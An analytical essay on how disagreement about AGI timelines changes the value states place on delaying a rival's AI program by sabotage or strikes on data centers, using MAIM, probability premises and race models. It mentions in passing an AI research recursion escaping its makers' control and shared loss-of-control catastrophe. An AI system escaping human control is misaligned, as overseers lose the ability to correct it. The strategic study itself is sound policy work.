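# How disagreement about AGI timelines changes the value of delay imposed by a strike

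## Strikes meant to delay a rival's AI program

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can try to slow it by breaking into the rival's computer networks, sabotaging equipment, or bombing the data centers where companies train and run their most capable systems. The rival can rebuild, so such an attack would probably delay a large program rather than end it. The value of that delay depends on when each side expects AI to become capable enough to change the balance of power between them. Experts disagree about that date by years, and in some cases by decades, and governments may disagree just as widely.

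Suppose State A damages State B's data centers, and engineers on both sides agree that B has lost six months. A's government expects AI to alter the military balance in about twenty years. It sees B's program as one of several industries that contribute to B's strength, and it calls the strike a limited measure, similar to a trade embargo but harsher. B's government expects the same change in two years. Before the strike, it expected to get there four months ahead of A, and now it expects to arrive two months behind. B's leaders tell their public that A has tried to decide who will dominate the rest of the century. Both governments believe what they say about the strike, and they agree on the damage.

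Data centers have already been attacked, though as part of a wider war. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, as Fortune (2026) reported. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, a venture of OpenAI and its partners, but did not carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts and have fixed, publicly known addresses, so an enemy can easily find them.

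### The vocabulary of delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, leaves the definition to each contributor. Karl Mueller, in his chapter, also requires the system to be able to improve itself without human help, because that ability leads enthusiasts to forecast explosive growth and new kinds of weapons. Superintelligence (ASI) is more advanced than AGI. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes it as AI that "greatly exceeds human abilities". Transformative AI is a looser term for AI of any design that is capable enough to change the economic or military balance between states.

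The *threshold* is the capability that a given side believes would shift power, and it matters more in a dispute between governments than the label "AGI". A *timeline* is a person's or government's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually shorten it to its median, the date by which they think the odds are even, so "a two-year timeline" can still leave a fair chance that the milestone takes ten years. The *lead* is the number of months by which one state expects to reach the threshold before the other. An *imposed delay* is the number of months by which an attack postpones the date when the target reaches it. In B's view, the lead in the case of A and B was four months and the imposed delay was six. The *value of delay* is the net gain or loss a side believes it gets from those months, and working it out from a forecast takes some arithmetic.

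Mueller loosely defines a *preventive attack* as an action that uses armed force or related means, such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. Lawyers and strategists distinguish it from preemption, in which a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to strike first. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because it depends partly on a forecast. A government that expects a rival to have superintelligence within months and use it against them will say that it faces an imminent danger, which it could hardly say if it expected the same thing in twenty years.

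### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will attack one another's AI projects. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI meets preventive sabotage from its rivals. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The paper argues that great powers are already in this situation and that governments should make it more stable.

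Hendrycks later restated the reasoning in a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The paper argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, because nothing would force it to keep them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to sole possession is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. A modest lead could then grow until nobody could close it. The recursion could also escape its makers' control, which gives even their allies a reason to want it stopped. Capable states have the means to disrupt frontier projects as well as the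 motive, because these projects depend on huge, conspicuous buildings, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.

The measures range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attack on data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that treating physical attack as a last resort is a weakness of the proposal because, if projects became very resistant to the subtler methods, only the threat of physical attack would remain and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on an escalation ladder in advance, so that each side can recognize a small act of sabotage as a warning. They also want governments to build up inspections until these can supplement espionage and sabotage. They intend the arrangement to hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to one that they can verify more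 reliably.

So MAIM is itself a way to buy time, and whether its threat deters a state depends on how much that state values the time. Critics at RAND saw part of this problem. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, they object that a state that halts its own program to avoid sabotage loses much the same as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would still have to spend heavily to harden its program, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the rival would read the hardening as proof of a bid for dominance. A state with a long timeline might harden its data centers for the same routine reasons that it hardens its power stations.

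The same critics doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of them repeats their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vacuous a term to serve as a threshold. They propose the recursion instead, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors is at least a recognizable activity, and they point out that deterrence has often worked with unclear thresholds. But an unclear threshold leaves more room for forecasts, because without a single event that marks the danger, each government has to decide for itself how close the rival has come.

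### An attack that costs six months

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restated the MAIM argument as three premises and assigned each a probability. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker for simplicity, but notes that the logic would apply to other pairs.

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. (About 70%.)
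2. Given that expectation, China will attack American AI development to prevent it. (About 60%.)
3. Given the attack, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (About 60%.)

Delaney defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. China might fear this if a rival gained the runaway lead that worries Hendrycks and Khoja, although even a superintelligence would have difficulty neutralizing a nuclear arsenal. Delaney finds the strategic logic for acting on that fear strong, but thinks China's institutions might balk, partly from fear of retaliation and partly because China might trust itself to follow close behind. As for whether the United States would retreat, he expects Washington to want a negotiated settlement far more than a major war, though hawks might prevail.

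Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This is valid as long as each figure is conditional on the one before, but Delaney acknowledges that later steps can also affect earlier ones, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate. The figures are one analyst's considered judgments and aren't based on a data set. They are mainly useful for showing which steps a reader would have to dispute to reach a different total.

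The premise about a Chinese attack holds only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. On these figures, there is a 42% chance that China both fears disempowerment and inflicts such a delay, and a 25% chance that it does both and the United States gives way.

Six months is a sensible cutoff for separating a serious blow from a nuisance, but the test doesn't account for what a month is worth to either side. Suppose that China is three months behind when it attacks and its own work continues undisturbed. A six-month delay would put it in front. If it is three years behind, the same delay leaves it two and a half years behind, and the attack would satisfy the premise about avoiding disempowerment while doing little to avoid it. Delaney gives the reason himself when he writes that there is no discrete threshold at which arriving a week early confers supremacy, and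 that the gap in capabilities is what counts. The test also leaves out how the target interprets the attack. Delaney warns that the target may read more aggression into it than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is so entangled with economic and military power.

### Beliefs and facts

Even if the value of a delay depends on when the AGI threshold will really arrive, Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the true rate of progress toward AGI or the true consequences of reaching it. On his account, competition over AI leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and they then conclude that using it is a good idea. Both steps depend on what leaders believe.

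Mueller does not foresee AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Even if he is right, a government that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon could attack next year. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel the same. He finds it equally possible that they would not want to attack, because they expect to copy American advances and put them to better use.

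A country that leads the race and faces an insecure rival should therefore avoid overselling what AGI will do for its power. Mueller doubts that Washington could follow this advice even if it wanted to, because companies and individuals that want to attract investment have a much louder voice on the subject. In later work, he and David Frelinger look for policies that depend less on anyone's forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes.

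This argument has limits, because beliefs depend partly on facts. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely enough to give Beijing a roughly accurate picture of the technology. He adds that tracking a rival's progress is much easier than predicting the effects of something unprecedented, and Mueller's point is strongest for such predictions. A spy can report how many processors a company has installed, but not when they will overturn the balance of power, because nobody knows. There is little evidence of what governments believe about that date.

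### What the two sides may be disagreeing about

When an attacker and a target value the same strike differently, the obvious explanation is that one thinks the threshold is near and the other thinks it is far off. Informed people do disagree about timelines. Mueller puts AGI no earlier than the 2030s, while in the same collection Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since Brundage's milestone demands less than Mueller's, and two governments could also be referring to different milestones.

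Two governments could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about how much power it will bring. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, argues that AGI will not make any state confident that it could disarm a nuclear rival that has deployed its forces sensibly, and that its coercive leverage over such a rival would therefore stay limited. A government that accepted this argument would see a six-month delay mainly as a loss of money and conventional military strength, even if AGI were two years away, while one that accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's view would see it as a matter of national survival. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the target's protest alone whether its leaders expect AGI soon or expect it to be very powerful.

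The attacker and the target may also disagree about how many months the attack has delayed the program. In the case of A and B, the engineers' agreement on six months was a simplification. A real attacker would have to estimate the delay from satellite images of a burned building. The target would know whether copies of its models had survived, how much spare computing capacity it had elsewhere, and how soon its suppliers could deliver replacements, and it would have good reasons to keep this information secret.

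## How a forecast turns months of delay into a gain or loss

Even if the attacker and the target agree on how many months a strike has set the target back, each government still has to decide what those months are worth. A delay postpones whatever benefits the technology will bring, and it gives the rival more time to get there first. When a government expects AGI to arrive has little effect on the loss from postponement, but it can have a very large effect on the loss from falling behind in the race, sometimes in the opposite direction from what most people would guess.

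No data exist for estimating either loss. The arithmetic below uses illustrative round numbers, mainly to show which assumptions matter.

### Postponed benefits

Governments, like investors, usually count a benefit for less the later it comes. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly rate at which they mark it down. Suppose a state expects to reach the threshold in *T* years and the prize will be worth 1 on the day it arrives. Today that prize is worth e^(−*rT*), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If a strike delays the program by *d* years, the prize is worth e^(−*r*(*T* + *d*)), and the loss is the difference:

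loss from postponement = e^(−*rT*) − e^(−*r*(*T* + *d*))

At a discount rate of 5%, a six-month delay lowers the present value from 0.905 to 0.882 if the threshold is two years away, a loss of about 2.2% of the prize. If the threshold is twenty years away, the value falls from 0.368 to 0.359, a loss of about 0.9%. The first loss is roughly 2.5 times the second. That ratio would be the same for a delay of one month or three years, because it depends only on the discount rate and the eighteen years between the two forecasts.

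*Against racing to AGI* says that many people would attach less importance to AGI if it were far in the future, and discounting is one reason why. But discounting accounts for only a factor of 2.5, which is too small to explain the disagreement between State A, which compares its strike to a trade embargo, and State B, which thinks it may have lost its chance to be the dominant power this century.

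### The chance of arriving first

Most of the difference comes from the race. The *gap* is the number of months by which the target reaches the threshold before the attacker does. Nobody knows the gap in advance, so we model it with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean is *g*, the target's expected lead, and its standard deviation is *s*, so the gap has about a two-in-three chance of falling within *s* months of *g*.

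The target arrives first if the gap turns out to be positive. The probability of that is Φ(*g*/*s*), where Φ (capital phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. A strike that imposes a delay of *d* months takes *d* off the expected gap and leaves *s* alone. Hence:

loss of position = Φ(*g*/*s*) − Φ((*g* − *d*)/*s*)

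If only two states are racing, the attacker's chance of arriving first rises by the same amount.

The forecast enters through *s*. When the threshold is close, today's leader will probably still be leading when it arrives. Over twenty years a rival can build chip factories, attract scientists or find a better method, and a lead of a few months says little about the eventual order of arrival. A simple way to represent this is to set *s* at a quarter of the time remaining until the target is due to reach the threshold, which gives 6 months for a two-year timeline and 60 months for a twenty-year one. The fraction is a guess. The results for two strikes are:

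| Target's lead (*g*) | Delay (*d*) | Time to threshold | Spread (*s*) | Chance of arriving first, before and after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 years | 6 months | 84% → 50% | 34 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 20 years | 60 months | 54% → 50% | 4 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.5 months | ~100% → ~100% | ~0 |
| 12 months | 3 months | 2 years | 6 months | 97.7% → 93.3% | 4.4 |
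| 12 months | 3 months | 20 years | 60 months | 57.9% → 56.0% | 2.0 |

In the first strike, the delay cancels the lead and leaves the race even. The target loses 34 points if the threshold is two years away and 4 points if it is twenty, so the loss is between eight and nine times as large on the short timeline. A more distant prize is also worth less today. Multiplied together, these two effects make the strike matter about 21 times as much on the short timeline as on the long one.

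Different timelines help explain why A and B disagree, even though neither government has miscalculated. B expected to lead by four months, and the strike delayed it by six. On B's two-year timeline, its chance of arriving first has fallen from 75% to 37%. If A accepts the same lead and delay but expects the threshold in twenty years, it calculates that B's chance has fallen from 53% to 49%.

On a long timeline, where *s* is much larger than both the lead and the delay, the loss is close to 0.4 × *d*/*s*. This approximation does not depend on the lead, and each month of delay adds about the same loss. On a short timeline, the months that close the gap matter far more than those that only narrow a huge lead or lengthen a deficit already too large to overcome.

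### Why a nearer threshold can make delay cheaper

This unevenness explains the results for the second strike in the table, in which the target leads by a year and loses three months. With the threshold six months away, the target's lead is eight standard deviations before the strike and six after it. Victory is practically certain either way, so the strike barely changes the target's chance of winning. The loss is 4.4 points when the threshold is two years away, peaks at just under 7 points at about three and a half years, and falls to 2 points at twenty years.

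Whether a nearer threshold makes delay more valuable therefore depends on how the delay compares with the target's lead. If the delay is at least as long as the lead, a nearer threshold always makes the strike more damaging to the target's position. If the delay is shorter, the damage grows as the threshold approaches and then shrinks towards zero. An attacker that is far behind and believes the threshold is very close therefore gains little from a small act of sabotage. It would have to inflict a delay longer than the target's lead, which would take a much bigger operation.

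The near-zero figure depends on the choice of *s*. If a target is six months from the threshold and a year ahead of its rival, the rival is eighteen months away, and the rival's date is surely uncertain by more than a few weeks. Setting *s* at a quarter of the time until the rival reaches the threshold changes the three losses to about 2, 7 and 2 points. The middle case is still the worst, but a target close to the threshold would no longer be indifferent to the strike.

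Both versions leave out what happens after the first arrival. A leader that expects to reach the threshold in six months may also want a year of undisturbed advantage to use what it has built, and a three-month delay takes a quarter of that year. For a government that wants this time, the probability of being first is too crude a measure of how delay affects it.

### When a timeline is a spread of dates

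So far each government has had a single date in mind. A full timeline covers many dates, so the calculation has to average the loss over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that the threshold is twenty years away and a 20% chance that it is two years away. An outsider who knew only the median of twenty years would estimate the loss from the first strike at 4 points. The correct average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 34, or about 10 points, and roughly two-thirds of it comes from the early date that the government thinks unlikely.

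A state with a long median timeline may therefore have good reason to be angry about losing six months. Two governments with the same median can also disagree about a strike if one thinks AGI could arrive early and the other has ruled that out.

### If both programs depend on the same discoveries

The weakest assumption is that *s* grows in proportion to the time remaining. It treats uncertainty about *when* the threshold will come and uncertainty about *who* will reach it first as the same thing. A government might have no idea whether a necessary discovery is five or thirty-five years away, yet be confident that both countries will use it within months of each other once someone makes it.

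If each side's arrival date has a standard deviation *u*, the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation *s* = *u* × √(2(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the correlation between the dates, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. At twenty years, with *u* at 60 months, a correlation of 0.5 gives the 60-month spread used in the table. A correlation of 0.9 cuts *s* to 27 months and raises the loss from the first strike to 9 points. At 0.99, *s* is under 9 months and the loss is 26 points. At that correlation, before discounting, a believer in a twenty-year timeline should value the six months almost as highly as a believer in a two-year one.

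A less extreme possibility is that the gap drifts through many small, unrelated accidents, so *s* would grow with the square root of time. Starting from 6 months at two years, it would reach 19 months at twenty, and the loss from the strike would be 12 points. The long-timeline loss could therefore be anywhere from 4 points to more than 30, depending on how the two programs are connected, and a forecast of the date alone is not enough to determine it.

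One reason to expect a strong connection is that knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower when researchers publish, employees change jobs and spies steal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through this spread, called diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them, about a tenth. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Diffusion tends to keep the gap from widening indefinitely, which is an argument for a small *s*.

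An attacker that is behind also slows itself by stopping the leader, if most of its progress comes from copying the leader. In Gan's calibration, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted, because there is less and less to copy as it closes in. A rough correction is to use 12 months instead of 6 for *g*. With that change, the target loses 14 points from a six-month delay at the two-year horizon, compared with 34 under the simple formula. A follower with as much computing power as the leader depends less on copying and catches up in 4.4 months, so the target loses about 37 points from the same delay.

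These numbers are uncertain. Gan takes the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is the value that makes the model reproduce it. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American work, or the reverse. The halt in the model is also voluntary, and a bombed laboratory might lose staff and momentum that a paused one would keep. Even so, an attacker that subtracts the months of damage from the target's lead may overestimate its gain.

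### The formula beside published models of the race

Economists and strategists have built several models of technology races between states. Most are designed to study whether states will race or hold back, not to estimate the value of a strike. But they all require a rule for who wins, and these rules closely resemble the one above.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states might find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligence, has the nearest match. In its model, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the frontrunner's capability advantage and σ is uncertainty about the technology. This logistic curve has almost the same S shape as Φ. A state that pauses while its rival races loses a fixed amount of Δ, 0.15 in the main case, just as a strike removes *d* months from the lead. For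 a frontrunner with an advantage of 0.15, pausing cuts the chance of winning from 82% to 50% when σ is 0.1, and from 68% to 50% when σ is 0.2. Doubling the uncertainty therefore nearly halves the loss from pausing, much as a longer timeline reduces the loss from a strike when *s* grows with the timeline.

The resemblance is limited because Δ combines computing power, research progress and national income and has no unit of time, while σ describes doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision and say a later model should add the passage of time, among other things. Their paper doesn't support any particular value of *s* in months.

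*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes time in the repeated version of its game. AGI arrives in each round with the same fixed probability, and two countries that follow the same strategy have equal chances of being first. A country's past work brings it no closer to AGI, so no country can have a lead.

Their game contains no strikes, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that the two sides are equally likely to break through in any month and that the expected wait for the first breakthrough is two years. If an attacker halts the target for six months, only the attacker can break through during that time, and its chance of doing so is about 12%. After that the race is even again. The target's chance of arriving first falls from 50% to 44%. With an expected wait of twenty years, it falls to 49.4%. The loss is still more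 than nine times as large with the shorter wait, but it is 6 percentage points, compared with 34 for the six-month lead in the table.

So a government that thinks AI progress comes from steadily accumulating computing power and experience will consider a strike during a close race much more serious than a government that thinks progress depends on a lucky insight. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a growing stock of knowledge could raise the probability of success from round to round. Companies are spending large sums on bigger data centers, which suggests that they, at least, believe progress accumulates.

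The same model also counts income earned before AGI arrives. Each round without AGI yields returns from ordinary AI, and these carry a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a round passes without AGI. With half-year rounds, this weight is 3 if the expected wait is two years and 39 if it is twenty. Interim income therefore dominates the calculation of a state with a long timeline, which is roughly how A sees B's program. A strike that stops data centers from earning for six months costs B that income under either forecast, so delay has a minimum value that does not depend on AGI.

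Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the benefits and risks, and they leave differing perceptions for future work. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the disagreement between A and B.

### What arriving first is worth

A drop of 34 points in the chance of winning matters only as much as the difference between winning and losing. Roussel and colleagues give the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if it is 0, the order of arrival makes no difference. With these payoffs, the value of a lost position is *W* times the drop in probability, and a government that also discounts the future gets:

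loss = e^(−*rT*) × *W* × [Φ(*g*/*s*) − Φ((*g* − *d*)/*s*)]

The postponement of benefits comes on top of this.

Other models also separate the chance of winning from the value of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state that breaks an agreement to hold back. The state's chance of winning the race that follows is near 50% if others detect the breach quickly, and much higher if it has time to build a lead. The model's user sets the value of winning separately. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the leader keeps a share 1 − *S* of the benefits and the follower gets *S*, which is expected to be close to zero.

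Both papers allow for a disaster that would hit winner and loser alike, such as the loss of control over an AI system. This shared risk makes winning the race matter less. If two states race and each accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, as Roussel and colleagues assume, the difference between winning and losing falls from *W* to 0.85*W*, because it doesn't matter who came first if the catastrophe happens.

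Because the risk is shared, a delay could also benefit everyone, including the target, if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, and half a year cuts it to about 60%. A strike is a poor way to get this benefit because it may interrupt the target's safety research along with everything else, while the attacker's program continues. Gan finds that some rules that slow the leader late in the race reduce the risk from the leader's own program but raise the risk to the world, because the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

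The high estimate of *W* rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Proponents of racing reason that AGI could automate most labor and so greatly speed up economic and technological progress, and that the resulting economic superiority would lead to military superiority. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) start from the weaker claim that AI *could* enable a decisive military advantage, and they think this possibility is enough to make states interfere with one another's programs. If AGI would give its holder a decisive advantage, *W* is close to 1 and the percentage points in the table need no adjustment.

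*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-round game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Raising the stakes by adding "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough makes the competition worse. This result assumes that such weapons are possible and is not evidence that they are.

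In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that *W* is small between nuclear powers. To escape mutual vulnerability, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A defense would face decoys, missiles that change course at random, and bombs smuggled into the country beforehand.

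Economic strength would not make up for this. Fearon points to North Korea, which no great power can safely invade even though its population is about 2% of China's and its economy is tiny. He compares serious conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and those since to auctions, which go to the side willing to accept more risk of nuclear damage. Reaching AGI six months early would make a state stronger, but it would give the state no particular advantage in a contest over who will accept more risk, since the other side may care more about what is at stake.

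Fearon writes that his argument does not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. It therefore counts against treating a short timeline as sufficient reason to fear a strike or to launch one. Suppose a government expects the threshold in two years, accepts his argument and so sets *W* at 0.05. After discounting, it would estimate the loss of position from the first strike in the table at about 1.5% of an all-or-nothing prize. A government that expects the threshold in twenty years and believes the winner takes everything would reach the same estimate. If it held that belief but expected the threshold in two years, its estimate would be 31%.

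Fearon's case is strongest on the question he asks, whether AGI would let one nuclear state conquer or coerce another. It is much less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons. Even between nuclear powers, he allows that AGI could help a state seize limited territory, for example if China tried to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Defenders could respond with better concealment and more mobile weapons, but these would take time to build, and he concedes that such lags could matter. Six months might be enough to decide a battle over an island but not global dominance, so *W* would be larger for a government mainly concerned with Taiwan than for one concerned only with its own survival.

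Another objection is that a sufficiently advanced system might do something nobody has thought of. Fearon replies that it is hard to discuss policy usefully if people can imagine any capability that physics permits. The threats would be endless, and the only rational response would be to try to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. This is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show that the probability of a decisive advantage is zero. A government that gives it a 20% chance, and otherwise expects *W* to be 0.05, should use an average of about 0.24. Its two-year valuation of the strike would then be around 7% of the prize, mostly because of the case Fearon considers far-fetched.

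Beliefs about *T* and *W* are unlikely to be independent. People who expect AI to take over AI research tend to expect both an early threshold and a winner who pulls far ahead. In Gan's scenario, progress from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists takes eighteen months, with the second half of that progress made in the last three. A rival six months behind at the finish would be less than halfway there. Someone who finds that scenario plausible has reason to think the order of arrival matters a great deal, while someone who expects slow progress over twenty years will probably expect the runner-up to be close behind and able to copy the winner. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar point about defeat, which is much less serious if the losers can catch up in time.

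Fearon's low value for *W* is advice about how much a government should value six months, but a frightened government may well act on a higher value, even if it is wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report Fearon's view alongside warnings that AI might locate submarines or build a leak-proof missile shield. They argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon thinks shorter timelines would probably be more destabilizing because they raise the risk of panicked responses.

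## How many months a strike would impose

The attacker and the target each have to estimate the length of the delay, although the calculations so far treated it as known, at three months in one case and six in another. The *intended delay* is the one the attacker aims to cause, the *achieved delay* is the one the strike actually causes, and the *perceived delay* is the one the target's leaders believe they have suffered. The leaders will base their response on the perceived delay.

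Nobody can observe the delay a strike caused, even years afterwards, because it depends on what would have happened without the strike. Engineers can count destroyed processors, but converting that count into months requires a theory of what drives AI progress, and people use the same theory to forecast AGI. Someone who attributes progress to growing computing power will expect a longer delay from the same damage than someone who thinks AGI still requires a new idea.

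### A model of lost computing power

In 2026 a researcher mentored by Oscar Delaney published a quantitative model of how much destroying computing power would delay American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the reply to MAIM's critics, commented on the work, but its conclusions count against physical attack as a lasting deterrent.

The model starts from the amount of *effective compute* that a developer would need to train a superintelligent system. Effective compute is physical computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, the same chips count for twice as much. The model takes the required amounts from the AI Futures Project, projects the growth of the world's chip supply, and divides the chips between the two countries. China's share falls from about 14% at the start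 to 9% by the date of the strike, because the model assumes it will lose some of its access to foreign chips. The model also converts computing power into software progress, since researchers need chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. A simulated strike removes a share of a country's chips, and the delay is how much later that country reaches the required amount of effective compute than it would have without the strike.

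The author's rough estimate of the delay is one to five years, depending on how much computing power the attacker destroys, whether the attack also reduces chip production, and whether the attacker keeps destroying replacements. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. A state determined to continue would eventually build superintelligence anyway.

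If the attacker destroys existing chips once and leaves production alone, the delay is small even when 90% of them are gone, because each year's new chips outnumber all the old ones. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year. A milestone that needs three times today's stock is then a year away. If the country loses 90% of its chips but still receives new ones on schedule, it reaches the milestone about three months late. If the milestone needs nine times today's stock, which would take two years without a strike, the strike delays it by about one month. This leaves out the research that the country could not do while it was short of chips, which the author's model includes. But it shows that two governments can agree on the physical damage and still estimate different delays, because they expect the milestone to require different amounts of computing power.

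Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. As a rough check on the model, the rule implies that a country that permanently lost 90% of its chips would be about one to two years behind where it would have been, which is at the low end of the model's range. A country that replaced the chips quickly would lose less time.

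### What the target does next

Much of the delay depends on how the target responds. In normal times, a country's chips belong to several competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers. After an attack on its territory, the government could take over most of the surviving chips, give them to the leading project and use them only for research. The model represents this by transferring 90% of surviving and newly built computing power to that project. This transfer nearly cancels the delay from a strike on both existing chips and chip production. After a weaker strike, the leading project can even end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

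A strike could leave one company with more chips than it had before if the government gives it most of the chips that survive. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of a country's chips, and a strike destroys 70% of the total. If the government gives one company 90% of what remains, that company has 27% of the original total, up from 20%.

An attacker therefore has to predict the target's political decisions as well as its engineering. A government that expects the threshold in two years and thinks its survival is at stake might well shut down commercial AI services to save a few months, while one that expects it in twenty years probably wouldn't. If State A thinks the threshold is far off and wrongly assumes that State B agrees, it will underestimate how hard B will work to recover, and the delay will be shorter than A intended.

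Other beliefs about AI also lower the estimate. *Against racing to AGI* argues that advances in algorithms don't depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, and that developers may eventually be able to advance the frontier without big data centers. Barnett and Scher, writing about how countries might verifiably roll back their AI programs, warn that a country with AI systems able to automate AI research could recover very quickly even with little computing power. To lengthen the recovery, it might have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones. A strike that left copies of such systems intact would have the same problem.

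The delay an attacker expects from a strike also depends on how it thinks superintelligence will be built. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. If Beijing shares that doubt, it will not expect destroying the data centers that train those models to delay superintelligence by much. Washington could expect the same destruction to delay it by years.

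Several of the model's assumptions could make its estimates too low. It assumes that the target keeps to its building plans whatever they cost, but investors and insurers may not want to pay after a bombing. The author acknowledges this and leaves open whether the government would make up the money. The model also covers only the loss of computing power, so it excludes deaths among researchers and attacks by other means. Other assumptions, such as that a strike destroys a fixed share of chips, could make the estimates too high. The author thinks an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, which would be enormously difficult against a nuclear-armed opponent.

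*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI competition. Chip supply disruptions slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This is weak support, because the game's rules already contain its designers' beliefs about how AI develops.

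### Delay to both programs

The race-position formula uses the change in the gap between the two programs, so any delay to the attacker's own program is subtracted from the delay to its rival's. In the author's view, a Chinese attack would be almost infeasible, and even a successful one would hurt China's chip supply, because China depends heavily on legal and smuggled imports. It would probably also provoke a counterstrike. If the American program lost twelve months and the Chinese program eight, China would gain only four months.

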